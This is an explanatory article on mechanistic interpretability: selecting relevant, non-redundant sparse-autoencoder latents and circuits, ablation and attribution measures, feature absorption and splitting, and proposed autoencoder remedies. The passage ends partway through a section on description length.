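# Selecting small, non-redundant sets of features and circuits to explain neural networks

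## What is selected, and how relevance and redundancy are measured

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Developers design the training process but not the mechanism it produces, so anyone who wants to know how a language model chooses a verb ending or recalls a monument's location has to work backwards from the finished network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

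The first step can yield thousands or even millions of candidate parts from a single method. A list of all of them would explain very little, so a useful explanation has to include only a few. A poor selection may include parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, or parts that matter but only repeat what other chosen parts supply.

Statisticians faced the same problem well before interpretability researchers did. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses gene data as a typical case, with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and usually fewer than 100 patients. It distinguishes relevant variables, which carry information about the outcome, from useful ones, which help a predictor that already has the others. A good subset may therefore leave out many relevant variables.

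### Activations, features and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, which researchers usually treat as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. A natural first guess is that each neuron, a unit that contributes one of these numbers, represents one thing.

That guess is mostly wrong. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues say that attention heads, which move information between token positions, are also polysemantic.

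The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this word is plural". In the simple model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i.$$

A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the overlapping features. The network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned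 with the neuron axes. In both cases, it makes sense to look for directions in the activation space, which may involve many neurons at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers $a$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

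The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $a$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $d$. Each entry is one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active, plus a constant. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $m$ is its width. Training minimises

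$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|a\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by a constant $\alpha$. Shu and colleagues explain the need for the second term: without it the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active, at the price of a worse reconstruction.

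The penalty has a side effect. Take one latent with a direction of length 1, whose correct value on some token is 2. Minimising $(2-a)^2 + \alpha a$ gives $a = 2 - \alpha/2$, so with $\alpha = 0.4$ the latent comes out at 1.8. Every active latent shrinks in this way, including those that ought to be large. The TopK variant avoids the problem by dropping the penalty. Its encoder is

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})),$$

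which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher thus fixes L0, the average number of latents active on one token, directly instead of hunting for an $\alpha$ that happens to produce it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that TopK beat the ReLU version on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, by a margin that grew with scale. The idea itself is older. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) had already described a version in which the encoder and decoder share one set of weights.

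Neither loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee recovering the network's actual features. In a larger dictionary, one broad latent may split into several narrower ones (feature splitting). A latent may also stay inactive on cases where a more specific latent activates instead (feature absorption). Shi and colleagues cite a control in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and researchers still need to measure its relevance to any behaviour.

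### Circuits and ablation

Latents describe what a network represents at one place, but explaining how a behaviour comes about also requires the connections between components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard picture, in which the model is a graph. Its nodes are components (attention heads, layers of neurons, or finer pieces), and an edge from $i$ to $j$ means that the output of $i$ is an input to $j$. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. To find one, they look for a subgraph, below some size limit, whose output stays as close as possible to the whole model's output when everything outside it is disabled. This closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. The work on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit provides formal tests for faithfulness and two related properties, completeness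 and minimality.

Ablation disables a component by replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning in the network. Resample ablation uses the component's value on a different input.

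The third option, resampling, is more precise because the researcher chooses the other input. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations on that prompt carry information about the landmark, but also that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Zeroing a component damages whatever information it carried. Replacing its value with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" is evidence that the component carries information about the landmark in particular. Taking the value from an Italian version of the sentence would instead test for the language of the prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an objection from earlier work that zeros and means both push the network too far from any state that a real input could produce. Resampling addresses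 this objection by using values from a real input. Its drawback is that a component with the same activations on both prompts will look irrelevant, however much the behaviour depends on it.

### Measuring relevance

The cheapest measures of relevance only observe. Label a set of inputs, for instance 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 otherwise, record a latent's activation on each, and compute the correlation. Its square is the share of the variation in the label that a straight-line fit on that latent accounts for. Correlation misses relationships that are not linear. Mutual information does not:

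$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

Mutual information equals zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and 1 bit when $X$ determines a yes-or-no label $Y$ whose two values are equally common. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that the probabilities are hard to estimate for continuous variables. One simple workaround for a latent is to record only whether it is active.

Neither measure establishes that the network uses the latent. A latent can track plurality perfectly while nothing downstream reads it. The ablation effect is a causal measure. Choose a number $M$ that summarises the behaviour, replace the latent's activation $a_i$ with an ablated value $a_i'$, and record the change:

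$$E_i = M(a_i) - M(a_i').$$

The choice of $M$ affects the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Components add to these scores roughly linearly. Probabilities don't change linearly with the scores, so adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

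Each ablation costs a fresh run of the model, so testing 100,000 latents separately takes 100,000 runs per input. Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient $\partial M/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as $a_i$ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network delivers it for every latent at once. Treating $M$ as a straight line between the two values gives the estimate

$$E_i \approx (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

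which for zero ablation is simply the activation times the gradient. Scores of this kind are attribution scores. They are accurate where $M$ really is close to a straight line over that interval and can be badly wrong where it bends.

Causal measures can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case where an edit changed the model's answer through a route that had been dormant before the edit, so the intervention's success pointed to the wrong mechanism. They also note that when a network has redundant pathways, ablation can make a feature it uses seem dispensable.

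### Measuring redundancy

Cosine similarity compares the decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ of two latents:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j) = \frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

A cosine similarity near 1 between two latents' decoder vectors means that both latents add vectors in nearly the same direction to the reconstruction. The calculation needs only the decoder matrix, not data, which is probably part of its appeal. But a wide dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable even between unrelated latents, and a modest cosine is weak evidence of redundancy. A cosine of zero doesn't rule out redundancy either, since two perpendicular directions can feed the same later component and push the output the same way.

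Co-activation measures how often two latents are active on the same tokens, rather than comparing their geometry. If one latent is active on 100 tokens, another on 80, and both on 60 of these, their overlap is 60 out of the 120 tokens on which at least one is active, or 0.5. The correlation between their activations is a finer measure because it also accounts for how strongly each latent is active.

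A latent that often activates together with another can still add information, as an example from Guyon and Elisseeff shows. Two classes of points are centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, and each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The coordinates correlate because both depend on the class. Their average still separates the classes better than either coordinate alone, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The second coordinate would add nothing only if it also had the same noise as the first. Similarly, two latents that both respond to plural nouns but make different mistakes can identify them better together than either can alone.

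The most direct measure asks what a candidate adds to the set already chosen. If $F(S)$ is any score for a set $S$, such as the share of the behaviour that the set reproduces, then candidate $i$ contributes

$$F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S).$$

This number can be large when $S$ is empty but is zero once $S$ contains a duplicate of the candidate, so it accounts for redundancy. It takes a lot of computation because it must be recomputed whenever $S$ changes, and thirty candidates have more than a billion subsets.

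### Relevance minus redundancy

Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information criteria of max-dependency, max-relevance, and min-redundancy*, proposed a compromise that has become the classical rule. Ideally one would pick the set that jointly has the most mutual information with the label, but that is difficult to implement directly. Their substitute, minimum redundancy maximum relevance or mRMR, uses only single candidates and pairs. Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, write it as a score for a whole set $S$ of size $s$:

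$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k\in S} D(X_k,Y) \;-\; \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{k\in S}\sum_{l\in S} D(X_k,X_l).$$

Here $D$ is a measure of dependence and $Y$ is the label. The first term is average relevance and the second is average redundancy. In practice one builds the set step by step, each time adding the candidate $j$ with the highest value of

$$D(X_j,Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} D(X_j,X_k).$$

Suppose there are three latents. A has relevance 0.60. B has relevance 0.58 and redundancy 0.55 with A. C has relevance 0.35 and redundancy 0.05 with A. A is selected first because it has the highest relevance and there is no redundancy to subtract yet. B then scores $0.58 - 0.55 = 0.03$ and C scores $0.35 - 0.05 = 0.30$, so C is selected second. Ranking by relevance alone would have selected A and B, even though B adds almost nothing to A.

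Averaging redundancy can hide a candidate's overlap with one member of the set. Suppose in the example that B and C also have redundancy 0.05. With A and C both in the set, B's average redundancy is $(0.55 + 0.05)/2 = 0.30$ and its score rises to 0.28, even though B is as close a copy of A as before. Using the largest redundancy instead of the mean would keep B's score at 0.03. The rule also ranks candidates without setting a stopping point, so the size of the set needs a separate decision.

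*Feature redundancy term variation for mutual information-based feature selection* raises a more basic objection, that a candidate can overlap heavily with a chosen feature and still add a lot of information about the label. For example, two latents may look redundant because both are active mainly on nouns, even though the small difference between them separates singular from plural. The article therefore proposes measuring how much information a candidate provides about the label given each feature already chosen.

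Peng notes in *mRMR Feature Selection (using mutual information computation)* that correlations, F-tests or distances can replace mutual information in the same framework. But relevance and redundancy must be measured on the same scale. If a cosine is subtracted from a logit difference, the size of the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Logic gates, noising and denoising

All the scores above except the contribution to a set measure candidates one at a time or in pairs. Three logic gates, OR, AND and XOR, show what such scores miss and how damaging a healthy run differs from repairing a damaged one.

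An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is on. In this example, both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising starts from the clean run and overwrites one part with its corrupted value. Switching off either input leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on, so both inputs get an ablation effect of zero, although the output depends only on them. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and overwrites one part with its clean value. Restoring either input brings the output back to 1, so both inputs get full credit.

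Attribution scores do no better than noising on an OR gate. Suppose we represent OR with the continuous function $M = \min(1, a+b)$. The function is flat at $a=b=1$, so both gradients are zero, and so are both attribution scores. Chen and colleagues likewise find that gradient-based edge rankings in the noising direction recover none of an OR gate's edges.

With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, the results are reversed. Corrupting either input in the clean run turns the output off, but restoring only one input in the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still off.

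A different family of scores fails on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, knowing one input leaves the output at even odds. Each input therefore has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the output, even though the two together determine it. The mRMR rule also fails, because it gives each input relevance 0 and redundancy 0, the same as pure noise. An intervention does detect both inputs, since flipping either one always flips the output. Averaging the signed changes would hide this effect, because half are increases and half are decreases, so they cancel.

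| Gate | Damage one input when both are on | Restore one input when both are off | Information from one random input about the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | no change | output restored | 0.31 bits |
| AND | output lost | no change | 0.31 bits |
| XOR | output flips | output flips | 0 bits |

The OR row also shows the difference between statistical redundancy, which is overlap in what the candidates reveal across a dataset, and causal redundancy, which is about what the network can do without on a given input. The two candidates are independent over random inputs, so mRMR measures no overlap and would select both. They are still causally redundant in the run where both are on, because each can fully replace the other.

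Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which shows which activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour, from denoising, which shows which were sufficient to restore it. Denoising can overstate the importance of a late component. In their toy circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps.

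OR gates also occur in real networks. Some attention heads do little until another head is ablated, and then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. Ablating the original head would then show only about 0.3 of its contribution, which is usually still detectable but would seriously understate the head's importance in a ranking.

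Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to classify edges. They search for a circuit by noising and again by denoising, then compare the two edge lists. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges, whose contributions simply sum. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Removing one OR edge had little effect, removing a second AND edge did little more damage than removing the first, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, as the backup story would predict. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still relies on this three-way division. However, the labels are reliable only if the two circuits match well, since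 a much larger noising circuit causes ADDER edges to be mislabelled as AND edges. The combined circuits are more complete than ordinary noising circuits but, as Chen and colleagues concede, only about as faithful.

A greedy search for a small set of edges keeps only one of an OR gate's two inputs, and the order of testing determines which one. The search tests edges in turn and drops any whose removal changes nothing. If it tests the first input first, it drops that input because the second is enough to preserve the output, and the second then becomes indispensable. Either choice gives an equally faithful and equally small circuit. Chen and colleagues measured this arbitrariness by extracting 30 circuits under different random seeds and counting the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, greedy searches that used noising alone disagreed on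 about 22 more edges than searches that used both directions. For a method that learns which edges to keep, the gap was about 90 edges.

Testing combinations of edges would in principle find every OR gate, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten thousand edges make about 50 million pairs, and testing every pair would still miss three interchangeable pathways for the same behaviour.

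## First-letter features: how one concept becomes several latents

Relevance and redundancy scores are computed for a fixed list of candidates. In a sparse autoencoder, training produces that list and may split what a person would count as one concept across several latents. First letters are a convenient test case because every word's first letter is known, so a researcher can check a supposed "starts with S" latent against the whole vocabulary.

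### The spelling experiment

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and with the SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. Their prompts gave the model a few solved examples, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation on the new word in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

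They trained a linear probe for each letter as a reference for how much first-letter information the activations contain. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights form a direction. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, had a clearly higher similarity than the rest.

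None of the SAEs matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, meaning the latents were nearly always right when active but missed many words. SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because results vary a lot between letters.

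In one of the misses, a latent for a specific word is active in place of the first-letter latent. In an SAE at layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", which the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on an S word, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

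Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. The behaviour score was the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this score far more than ablating any other latent. The drop might have come from something else in latent 1085, such as the meaning of "short", so Chanin and colleagues removed only the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect.

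This is called feature absorption. Anyone who read the top examples for latent 6510 would describe it as "starts with S", but a circuit built on that description would not explain why the latent doesn't fire on "short".

### From one word to a rate

A concept can also split into latents that are easy to recognise. In an SAE at layer 0, one latent is active on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of feature splitting fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is sometimes needed. To detect it, they train a probe on the best $k$ latents for a letter and then on the best $k+1$. If the extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

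The absorption measure starts from these latents. It looks for words on which all of them are inactive but which the linear probe classifies correctly. A gradient-based approximation to ablation then ranks the latents that are active on each word. The word counts as a case of absorption if the top latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The rate is

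$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe gets right}}.$$

The absorption rate rose with the SAE's width and sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which included both ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and TopK SAEs. Changing the width or L0 reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

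These rates are probably underestimates because the measure ignores words on which the main latent is only weakly active and words where several latents share the absorbed information. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved the information about the first letter to the final position, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

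### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose 20% of tokens contain $f_1$ alone, 5% contain both, and the rest contain neither. No token contains $f_2$ alone, because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues analyse a family of autoencoders in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

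$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot x\big),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2\cdot x),\quad \hat{x}=a_1f_1+a_2(f_2+\delta f_1).$$

On a token with $f_1$ alone, $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short", $x=f_1+f_2$, so $a_1=1-\delta$ and $a_2=1$, and

$$\hat{x}=(1-\delta)f_1+f_2+\delta f_1=f_1+f_2.$$

This is also exact for every $\delta$, but the sparsity penalty depends on $\delta$. Averaged over all tokens, the sum of the activations is $0.20+0.05(2-\delta)$, which falls from 0.30 without absorption ($\delta=0$) to 0.25 with full absorption ($\delta=1$). Training can therefore lower the loss by making the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short".

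The calculation slightly overstates how much absorption reduces activation, because the second decoder direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises and a longer direction needs less activation. Many SAEs fix the length of these directions at 1. Then $a_2$ on "short" becomes $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and with full absorption the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1. The average still drops, from 0.30 to about 0.27. TopK SAEs don't penalize total activation, but full absorption uses one of the $k$ allowed latents where separate features would use two, which frees a place for another latent.

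Training small SAEs on artificial data gave the same result. When four features occurred independently, four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was inactive on inputs with both features, and the latent for feature 1 included both features' directions. Absorption can also be partial. When feature 0 varied in strength, its latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with both features, and was inactive when feature 0 was weak. When 5% of feature 1's occurrences were without feature 0, the latent for feature 0 was still weaker on inputs with both features, at 0.67.

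Absorption also distorts the usual measures of redundancy. In the example with "short", the separate latents have a cosine similarity of 0 and an overlap of 0.2, since both are active on 5% of tokens and at least one is active on 25%. Full absorption raises the cosine similarity to 0.71 and lowers the overlap to 0. A selection rule based on directions would then treat the latents as partly redundant, while one based on co-activation would treat them as unrelated.

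### When splitting is optimal

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, generalises the argument by asking which pairs of latents can exist in a dictionary that minimises the loss. Suppose a latent for "dog" and one for "labrador" have activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, with an angle $\theta$ between their directions. The rescaled activation $\tilde{z}_2=(z_2-\bar{z}_2)/\bar{z}_2$, where $\bar{z}_2$ is the average of $z_2$, equals $-1$ when the "labrador" latent is inactive. For two latents, Dorrell's condition requires $-\cos\theta$ to lie between the smallest and largest values of $\tilde{z}_2$ on tokens where "dog" is inactive.

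But "labrador" is always inactive on those tokens, so the only value is $-1$. The condition then forces $\cos\theta=1$, so the two latents point in the same direction and are really one. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a specific latent that is active only alongside it. Splitting avoids this by giving each breed its own latent, so that no two are active together. On this account, absorption is splitting with a leftover category, because "dog" becomes "dog, but none of the breeds with their own latent".

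Latents keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider. If two perpendicular latents each have activation 1 on some token, a new latent pointing along their sum can reconstruct that sum with an activation of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. With unlimited width, every direction in the data, measured from a central point, gets its own latent, except that points close enough to the centre need none.

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used in training, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words in English text was active very widely on French Wikipedia, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was active. So two latents may look like separate categories on one dataset and like a general and a specific latent on another. The theory covers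 an idealised autoencoder whose encoder always finds the best activations, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

A dictionary that is too narrow may have a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent. Dorrell shows that the optimal "dog" direction then has to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. This corresponds to hedging, in which a latent mixes in related features that have no latent of their own. Shi and colleagues list hedging alongside splitting and absorption. With the frequencies from the "short" example and only one latent, the direction that minimises squared error is roughly $f_1+0.24f_2$, about 13 degrees away from "starts with S". Widening the dictionary should reduce hedging but make absorption worse, so the choice of width can't solve both problems.

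### Composite latents and dictionaries of different sizes

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but an SAE can also activate fewer latents by combining two features that often occur together. This is called feature composition. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for composition in the latents of a trained SAE. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions to rebuild each direction as a sum of a few broader ones. In earlier work on the same technique, which Chanin and colleagues cite, an "Einstein" latent broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would lead us to expect the last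 part, a first-letter feature inside the latent for a particular name.

Their other technique, SAE stitching, compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from the larger one into the smaller. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the smaller dictionary already covers the latent's content, adding it worsens the reconstruction, and it is useful only as a replacement for the old latents. Larger dictionaries contain both kinds.

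This is a serious problem for the idea of one correct set of atomic features. The smaller dictionary is incomplete, since some latents in the larger one are new, and the larger dictionary isn't fully atomic, since some of its latents break down into broader parts. The network may still have basic units, but neither dictionary is an exact list of them. The number of latents in an explanation therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and an explanation with five latents isn't necessarily simpler than one with eight from a different SAE.

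### Changing how the autoencoder trains

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the latents in nested dictionaries and require each dictionary to reconstruct the input alone. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a "starts with S" latent but none for "short". If the S latent is active on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $f_1$ but misses $f_2$, with a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. When "short" makes up 5% of tokens, leaving the S latent inactive on it adds 0.05 to the average error and lowers the sparsity penalty by only about 0.03 times its weight, so absorption increases the loss if that weight is below 1. The incentive for absorption returns if both latents are in the smallest dictionary. One would also expect hedging in narrow inner dictionaries.

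OrtSAE (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes cosine similarity between decoder directions. This discourages a latent for the word "short" from containing the "starts with S" direction, but it doesn't directly affect whether the "starts with S" latent is active.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises activations across a whole batch of tokens. It treats each latent's activations on the batch as a vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors. Suppose a concept has activation 1 on 100 tokens. One latent covering all of them has length 10, while two latents covering 50 each have a total length of 14.1. The ordinary sparsity penalty is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't favour either arrangement.

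Over 1,000 tokens of the "short" example, the lengths add up to 22.9 for separate latents and 24.1 for full absorption, so this penalty favours separation. But absorption with $\delta=1/3$ would give 22.4, lower than either, so penalising the lengths alone would limit absorption here but not eliminate it. C2R also multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular. It applies the penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for the lengths depends on a condition, which held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

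They compared these methods using code from SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues that includes the first-letter absorption test. Each SAE had 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 100 active per token. The results are averages over five training runs. All the methods build on Batch TopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

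| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Composition | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

Composition here is the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The last column measures how closely the model's output distribution matches the original when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, where 1 means no change.

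Jin and colleagues write that C2R has the best absorption score, but Matryoshka's is clearly lower (better) in their own results. Elsewhere they discount Matryoshka because it reconstructs less faithfully. It does, but the gap on this measure is only about 0.003, which many users would probably accept. The difference in absorption between C2R and OrtSAE is within the reported uncertainty. Both methods also push decoder directions apart during training, which partly explains their low composition scores. The splitting column is not very informative, because even Batch TopK needs only about 1.1 latents per letter.

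The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Each latent below the top level has a parent that must be active whenever the latent is. As with Matryoshka, each level must reconstruct the input together with the levels above it. During training, the method also moves dead latents (those that are never active) to parents with more error left to explain.

Cao and colleagues also show that joint activity is weak evidence of a real hierarchy. One latent in their SAE responds to time words such as "today" and "morning". The usual test counts it as a parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", but only because it has small stray activations on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption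 and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction, but they had more dead latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, another design meant to capture hierarchies, did worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting.

### Splitting as a sign of real structure

These remedies all rest on the assumption that a split is a defect of the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a split can also reflect how the network represents a concept. They cite evidence that language models represent some concepts, such as days and colours, as circles rather than single directions. A circle needs two dimensions, so a latent with one direction can't represent the whole circle.

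Suppose an SAE may use only one direction at a time to rebuild points on a circle of radius 1, with an error of at most 0.1. Each line through the centre covers the points within about 5.7 degrees of it, so covering the circle takes 16 lines, or 32 directions if activations can't be negative. For a feature with $d$ dimensions and radius $t$, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Using two perpendicular lines at once would rebuild the circle exactly, but it would incur a higher sparsity penalty, so training moves towards many narrow latents.

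Their alternative, SASA, uses groups of directions as its basic units. The encoder selects a few groups for each token, and there is no penalty for using several directions within a group. A separate penalty keeps each group from using more dimensions than it needs. On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with the same data and training budget, SASA averaged 4.6% absorption, against 11.4% for TopK and 19.2% for Batch TopK. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 98.9% against 99.3%. On Mistral-7B the improvement over an existing SAE was smaller, from 24.0% to 18.3%, although SASA trained on half as many tokens. Neither comparison included Matryoshka. Absorption in the standard designs at layer 7 ranged from 11.4% to 55.3%, so choosing a different standard design can reduce it as much as adding a remedy.

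The lower absorption on first letters shows that grouping directions helps, but not that the model stores letters as planes or circles, since the proof assumes features that already have several dimensions. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary splits a hierarchy whether or not the network represents the general concept separately, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks a separate representation. Seven latents for the days of the week could come from seven separate features, from one circle, or from a general "day" feature with seven refinements. To distinguish these, researchers would have to test what later layers respond to, for example by moving an activation partway round the supposed circle and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

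## How many latents a dictionary needs: description length and a core of 197

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing, among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the one that communicates the activations in the fewest bits. Selecting on reconstruction error alone would keep favouring wider dictionaries, even when the extra latents only split up existing ones. Selecting on L0 doesn't prevent this either, since a wide enough dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reach an L0 of 1.

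### The cost of a token in bits

Suppose one researcher sends a network's activations to another. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the vector with the decoder. Naming one of $m$ latents takes $\log_2 m$ bits. If the strength of each active latent takes another $B$ bits, a token costs roughly

$$L_0(\log_2 m + B).$$

Widening the dictionary makes each name longer but usually lets fewer latents reach the same error. Here are three made-up dictionaries with equal error and 8 bits per coefficient:

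| Width | L0 | Bits to name a latent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 40 | 14 | 880 |
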